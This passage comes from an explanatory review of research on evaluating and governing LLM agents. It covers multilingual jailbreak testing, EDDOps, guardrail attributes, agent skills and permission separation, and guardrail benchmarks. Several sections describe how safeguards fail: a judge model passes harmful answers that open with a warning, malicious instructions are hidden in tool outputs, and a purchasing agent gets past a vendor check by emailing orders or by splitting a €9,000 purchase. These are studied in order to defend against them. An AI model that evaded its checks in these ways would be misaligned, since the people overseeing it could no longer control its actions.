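The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Translating the set into the other nine languages, in some cases only partially, produced more than 6,000 new prompts. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human annotators then checked its verdicts and overruled those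 they disagreed with.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of these responses were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other.

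The model used as a judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% of the responses in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful help.

Local law also changed what counted as a failure. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese responses, pointed out that Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so a helpful answer was harmless there.

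Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they rest on one run per language and few annotators. The testers put the system's instructions and the jailbreak into one message, whereas many products keep them separate. In the 2024 framework's terms, this was a model evaluation, and a hospital's finished assistant might do better or worse. In a follow-up exercise on agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants used two judge models and translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task.

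### Evaluation-driven development

Xia also led his group's attempt to make evaluation part of how developers build and run agents. The group first presented it in November 2024 as evaluation-driven development. The latest version uses the name "evaluation-driven development and operations" (EDDOps) because much of it concerns agents already in use.

The name EDDOps recalls test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test first and then works on the code until it passes. That method suits a program that behaves the same way every time and whose correct behaviour the programmer can state in advance. But an agent may receive a vague goal, take a different route to it on each attempt and meet situations that nobody wrote a test for. Under EDDOps, developers therefore keep evaluating an agent and adding tests after its release.

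The team based the approach on a multivocal review of 134 academic papers and 27 practitioner sources.

| Finding | Academic papers (134) | Practitioner sources (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate only before release | 125 (93%) | 12 (44%) |
| Evaluate continuously | 6 (4%) | 11 (41%) |
| Use only fixed test cases | 131 (98%) | 22 (81%) |
| Use the results to improve the agent | 39 (29%) | 22 (81%) |
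| Rely on automated evaluators alone | 118 (88%) | 12 (44%) |

The contrast exists partly because academics who publish benchmarks usually have no deployed product to monitor, and companies that write about their evaluations are likely to describe their better practices.

Another of the review's counts is doubtful. The team reports that 89 academic papers rely mainly on overall scores such as success rates, 29 examine intermediate steps and 16 do both. It gives the same three numbers for papers that evaluate models, systems and both, and the practitioner counts match too. Two different questions are unlikely to split 161 sources identically, so the team may have used one classification for both. That weakens its finding that two-thirds of academic papers concentrate on the model, which is the review's most direct evidence for the 2024 framework's argument.

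### The four steps, and a tax assistant

The process has four steps. The team tried it on an assistant for Australian tax professionals, which looks up Australian Taxation Office documents before it answers.

Developers first base an evaluation plan on the users' goals, the legal and ethical requirements and an initial design of the agent. They rank possible failures by severity, by the sensitivity of the field and by how much risk the people involved will accept. Nobody can measure these risks well early in a project, so the researchers suggest reasoning forward from the design to possible harms, and backward from a harm to the threshold that an early test should enforce. In the tax project, the main concerns included invented advice that could cost a client money and users typing in personal financial data.

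The second step is to collect test cases. Developers start with public benchmarks, add material from the field, ask experts for difficult cases and use a language model to generate rare ones. The tax team began with DeepEval, a general toolkit for scoring the output of language models, and then built tax-specific tests with tax professionals and representatives of the tax office. Questions about tax strategy can have several defensible answers, so the team gave particular weight to relevance. The team didn't need generated cases because it had enough real data.

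In the third step, developers evaluate the agent "offline", under controlled conditions before release, and "online", while people use it. They examine the final answer and intermediate products, such as the agent's plan and the documents it retrieved. If the tax assistant gives bad advice, developers can use these to tell whether it found the wrong ruling or misread the right one. Automated evaluators handle routine cases, and people review cases that are ambiguous or high-risk, or that the evaluator judges with low confidence.

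The multilingual exercise shows a problem with this division of labour. Its judge model accepted harmful responses because they began with a warning. An evaluator that makes such a mistake with high confidence will not flag the response for human review, so developers would also need people to check a sample of the responses it passes.

The fourth step is to act on the results. The agent can make some changes while it runs, such as switching to another tool when one keeps failing, or remembering that a user who wrote "monthly" meant "quarterly". Larger changes, such as a stricter guardrail or a different model, wait for redevelopment. The team warns that too many adjustments during operation can make an agent unstable. Each adjustment also makes the running agent a little different from the one that passed the tests before release, so those results become weaker evidence about it.

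The process comes with a reference architecture, which is a reusable template for the parts of a system and their connections. It has three layers. The supply chain layer covers planning, data, choosing the model and building the system. It also keeps a store of test cases and results, along with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The agent layer contains the agent's planning, memory and guardrails, and its links to users and tools. The operation layer contains the evaluators and the monitoring. When monitoring detects something unusual, it triggers an evaluation, and the result can change the agent's behaviour or add a new test case to the store.

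### How the team tested the approach

The tax project shows that developers can follow the steps on a real product. But the team took part mainly before release and tried the monitoring tools only in a simulated setting, so the trial did not cover evaluation in live use, the practice the review had found most neglected. The team says it found and fixed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, but it gives no before-and-after error rates and had no comparison project that used ordinary testing.

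The team also compared the process with three accounts of industry practice, including posts by Microsoft and Cognition AI, and found that they agreed with it. The team had already drawn on two of these accounts when describing the process, so the agreement of those two adds little support.

The team compared the architecture with two earlier designs by members of the same group and reasoned through each quality attribute in ISO/IEC 25010, an international software standard. Under reliability, for example, they cite the layers of guardrails and the real-time alerts. This shows that the design has a part intended for each attribute. Developers would have to build the whole architecture and run an agent on it to find out whether those parts catch failures.

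## Guardrails and the governance of running agents (2024 to 2026)

Tests before release cannot cover everything an agent will encounter in use, so developers also need controls that act while it runs. Xia's 2024 evaluation framework briefly discusses how to judge such controls. His 2026 papers cover the larger body of software that runs an agent and limits what it can do.

### Four attributes of a guardrail

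Xia and Zhu give more weight to guardrails outside the model, such as software that checks its outputs or restricts its actions, than to those built in during training. Though they don't argue the point at length, one practical reason is that a hospital that buys an assistant usually cannot retrain the language model inside it but can add a filter or withhold a tool.

The paper proposes four attributes for evaluating guardrails. Generalisability is whether a guardrail stays effective across models, systems and contexts. Customisability is whether a deployer can adjust it to local needs. Interpretability is whether people can understand it, and standards alignment is whether it follows established safety, ethical and legal frameworks.

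The authors illustrate customisability with a self-driving car. When the driver's hands leave the wheel, the guardrail might issue a warning in one region and start slowing the car down in another. Customisability need not conflict with generalisability here, because the same sensor could detect the driver's hands in both regions while the manufacturer sets the response for each. Drivers would also need to understand why the car was slowing down, and the manufacturer would have to check each response against local rules.

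Xia and Zhu set effectiveness aside to concentrate on the characteristics of guardrails themselves, so none of the four attributes measures how often a guardrail works. A detector could have all four and still miss a driver who has hung a weight on the steering wheel. An evaluator would therefore also have to count missed hazards and false alarms.

*Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (2024), Data61's taxonomy of runtime guardrails, was written by Md Shamsujjoha, Qinghua Lu, Dehai Zhao and Liming Zhu, not by Xia. Its 14 quality attributes include three of Xia's four by name. The taxonomy draws on 32 studies and treats every guardrail as having gaps, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, so designers should stack several and let one catch what another misses. One layer might remove personal data from a user's prompt, another might check the agent's plan, and a third might restrict its tools.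 This works only if the layers have different gaps. Three layers that rely on the same language model could all accept the same disguised attack. Testing the architecture in operation was outside the paper's scope.

### Operating agents

AgentOps is the work of keeping agents running safely once people use them, including monitoring, logging and analysing what they do. *A Taxonomy of AgentOps for Enabling Observability of Foundation Model based Agents* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) classifies the information that makes an agent observable, meaning its operators can tell from the records what it did.

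Xia led the later *AgentOps Pattern Catalogue*, which appeared in Information and Software Technology in 2026, according to his University of Adelaide profile. Its subtitle refers to architectural patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems, for "safe and observable operations" of agents. Xia's co-authors include Lu, Zhu and Dino Sejdinovic, a colleague in Adelaide. The similarly named *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) is a separate work with 18 patterns for designing agents. Lu and Zhu contributed to it, but Xia did not.

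### What an agent skill is

Xia also led *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which concerns skills, an increasingly common part of agents. A skill is a reusable package of guidance stored outside the model. It is often a set of written instructions with reference files and scripts, though some skills are programs that alter the actions an agent proposes. A company can inspect or revise a skill without retraining the model.

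The harness, the software around the model, then has to determine which skills the agent can see, when to load them and what the agent may do while using them. It also supplies the model with information, runs its tools and records the results.

The paper distinguishes a stored skill from its use in a particular run and from the behaviour that follows. Its example is Anthropic's published skill for working with PDF files. The stored package, or "skill artefact", contains a main instruction file, a second file about forms and some helper scripts. When Claude reads the main file and then the file about forms, the skill becomes a "skill-in-use". The actions and outputs that the records link to the skill-in-use are "skill-mediated behaviour". Reading the files is one such action, but it shows only that Claude loaded the instructions, not that it carried them out.

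This distinction matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the hospital's assistant has a skill for writing discharge letters that includes a step to check every dosage, but the assistant produces a letter with a dosage missing. The hospital has to find out whether the stored skill contained the check, whether the assistant loaded that version for this letter, and whether it then performed the check. A list of installed skills can help answer only the first question.

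### Why instructions do not grant permission

The letter-writing skill might also include an instruction to email the finished letter to the patient's family doctor. The host, meaning the application or platform that runs the agent, has to decide whether to allow this, because the instruction itself doesn't give the assistant permission to send email.

Xia and colleagues want this separation because organisations share skills, while credentials and approval rules differ between workplaces. The separation also helps security, because if a sentence in a skill could grant permission, anyone able to edit the skill could extend the agent's powers.

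In practice the boundary is less clear, because some skills include a formal list of the tools they need, and a host can take that list into account. One skill in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lists three commands for saving changes to a program. If the host's policy honours the list, the agent can run those commands without asking for approval, but only during the turn in which someone invokes the skill. The instructions can stay in the model's context for longer, so on a later turn the agent may still have the procedure but need approval to carry it out.

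A skill's declaration can also cover more than the skill needs. The documentation for GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, describes a skill that converts images with a single script. Its declaration can include a request for advance approval of the shell, the program through which an agent runs all kinds of commands. Xia and colleagues therefore advise reviewing a skill's scripts as well as its instructions before accepting such a request. The same declaration field had no effect on permissions in a third product they tested, so moving a skill between products can change what it allows.

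### Ten patterns

The team conducted a multivocal review in May 2026. It kept 51 academic papers and 36 agent systems, using only the developers' own material for the systems. It extracted 342 practices from these sources, grouped them into 50 candidate patterns and consolidated those into ten.

Five core patterns cover the life of a skill in use:

- *Progressive Skill Activation* shows the agent a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions only when it needs them. This saves space and keeps irrelevant guidance out of the model's context.
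- *Skill–Execution Authority Separation* leaves permissions to the host.
- *Verifiable Skill Contract* attaches criteria to a skill and gives a separate checker the job of comparing them with what happened, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own report of success.
- *Runtime Skill Bill of Materials* records which skills took part in a run.
- *Skill–Agent Co-Evolution Loop* uses experience from runs to propose changes to stored skills, and requires validation before other agents receive them.

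The supporting patterns deal with narrower decisions: which skills are eligible for use, which version takes priority when a company and a project define competing ones, which files and scripts to supply, and how to package a skill with the code it needs.

The last supporting pattern, *Runtime Skill Repair*, changes how a skill operates during one run and leaves the stored copy unchanged. In a research system that the paper cites, a skill for editing addresses was written for a drop-down list of states, but the site had a text box. The system repaired that step, kept the work it had completed and continued. If it had rewritten the stored skill immediately, the new version might have failed on every site that uses a drop-down list.

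The runtime bill of materials extends Xia's earlier work on AI bills of materials from whole products to single runs. For the discharge letter, the record would identify the run, the skill and its version. It would show which skills the assistant saw, which it loaded and which the host excluded, and connect each permission decision to the action it governed. The hospital could then tell whether the assistant used an outdated version of the dosage check, but could not prove that the old version caused the mistake, since the record establishes only an association.

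Such a record requires a stable identifier for every skill, version, run and decision. The authors warn that an incomplete record can create false assurance. They assembled the full pattern from mechanisms in different sources and present it as a proposal.

### Four layers and eight products

The patterns fit into a reference architecture whose four layers contain nine responsibilities in total. Shared policies and identifiers connect the layers. In October 2026 the team compared the architecture with eight products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Copilot CLI and Microsoft Agent Framework. They rated each product on each responsibility, giving 72 ratings.

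| Layer | What it governs | Realised | Realised under certain conditions | Partial or not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | Stored skills and their updates | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Mediation | Which skills take part in a run, and how | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution Control | What the agent may do | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Evidence & Feedback | Records, checks and revisions | 1 | 9 | 14 |

Evidence and feedback account for 14 of the 15 weak ratings. For five of the eight products, the team could not fully connect the skills in a run, the permission decisions and the results. Claude Code and Codex can make that connection if the user configures their logging, but the log formats the team examined identify a skill but not its revision. A company that has changed its dosage check twice would need other records to tell which version the agent used.

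This contrast may come partly from how the team built the architecture. Eleven of the 14 weak ratings concern recording and verification, where the patterns rest mainly on research systems. All eight products were also among the 36 systems in the review, so it is not surprising that they match the layers that draw heavily on existing products and fall short on ideas from research papers.

Xia assigned the ratings alone, using public documentation and code, so a weak rating may mean only that a vendor has not described a feature. Missing documentation still matters to a buyer who has to explain an agent's actions to an auditor. The eight products are not a random sample, so the counts cannot show how common these weaknesses are across the industry.

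The researchers also used the architecture to design checks for two working agent products, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent. In both, the checks exposed gaps between the documented controls and what the software did. The researchers had scripted the proposed actions and changes in advance, so they could attribute the results to the surrounding software and not to a model's choices. These results are better evidence of the architecture's usefulness than the ratings are, because they revealed faults that someone could fix. But the researchers did not compare the architecture with an ordinary security review, which might have found the same faults.

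### What a runtime guardrail cannot fix

Even a reliable guardrail may be the wrong place to enforce a rule. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) argues that runtime guardrails are one layer of governance, alongside an organisation's objectives, the design of the system and later audits. He concludes that filtering an agent's actions usually cannot make the agent safe if its designers have given it broad access to tools it doesn't need.

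Koch's example is a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a company. A guardrail can easily enforce a rule that only approved vendors may receive orders, by checking the vendor's identifier against a list before the agent places an order. The rule is clear, the necessary information is available in time, and a mistaken order may be hard to undo. A guardrail can also hold any purchase above €5,000 for human approval.

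The company may also want its ranking of suppliers to be fair and open to challenge. A simple check at purchase time cannot determine whether a ranking is fair, so Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

An agent with access to a general email account might also bypass the approved-vendor check by emailing an order to an unapproved vendor. Designers can prevent this by giving the agent only purchasing tools. Steps that look harmless individually can still cause trouble together. An agent could split a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500, and a guardrail that checked each order separately would approve both.

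Koch offers a method for deciding where to place controls but has not tested it on a working agent. His claim about broad access is still plausible, since every extra tool gives the guardrail more actions to check.

### How well guardrails perform

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of guardrails on agents in fields such as customer service, email and finance. Most of the authors work at Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the study. Of the benchmark's 580 scenarios, 182 include a complication such as missing data or malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

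Before each tool call runs, the guardrails check for invalid arguments, necessary tools that the agent has skipped, and irrelevant or redundant calls. If they find a problem, they send the agent feedback and let it retry up to twice. If the problem persists, they block the call and alert a person.

Without guardrails, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 on the LlamaIndex platform passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. The guardrails turned 30 of the failures into successes and caused two scenarios that had passed to fail. The success rate rose from about 74% to 79%, with few false alarms, but four-fifths of the original failures remained.

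Guardrails raised the average scores of all six models in the study by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt was less effective for every model and made almost no difference to the strongest ones. These results partly support Xia and Zhu's preference for controls outside the model, although Naik and colleagues did not compare guardrails with safeguards built in during training.

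The benchmark measures reliability more than protection from serious harm. In nearly half of its errors, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make a necessary tool call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, powered the guardrails and judged the results. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but a guardrail may score higher when it and the judge apply the same standard of correctness. Newer versions have since replaced the leading models in the study, so current agents may fail less often or in other ways.

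Newer guardrails still raise false alarms and miss unsafe actions. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail that also inspects tool calls before they run. An analysis of 575 of its errors found 307 false alarms and 268 misses. About 44% of the false alarms involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. The paper suggests that better tracking of what an agent is authorized to do could help the guardrail detect unsafe sequences of actions. The architecture in *Harnessing Agent Skills* would keep some of this information, because it connects permission decisions to the actions they govern.

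Xia's papers are already consistent with much of Koch's argument. The 2024 framework treats guardrails as one influence on what a system can do, along with its tools and users, and evaluation-driven development combines guardrails with testing and monitoring. *Harnessing Agent Skills* goes further by separating the decision to permit an action from the enforcement of that decision. It also calls for controls on which skills reach the agent and for records that people can review afterwards.

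The skills architecture derives an agent's permissions from the policies of the host and the protected resources, but it does not prescribe how narrow those policies should be. A hospital could implement all nine responsibilities and still give its letter-writing assistant access to the payroll system, and the records would correctly show that the hospital's policy allowed this access.
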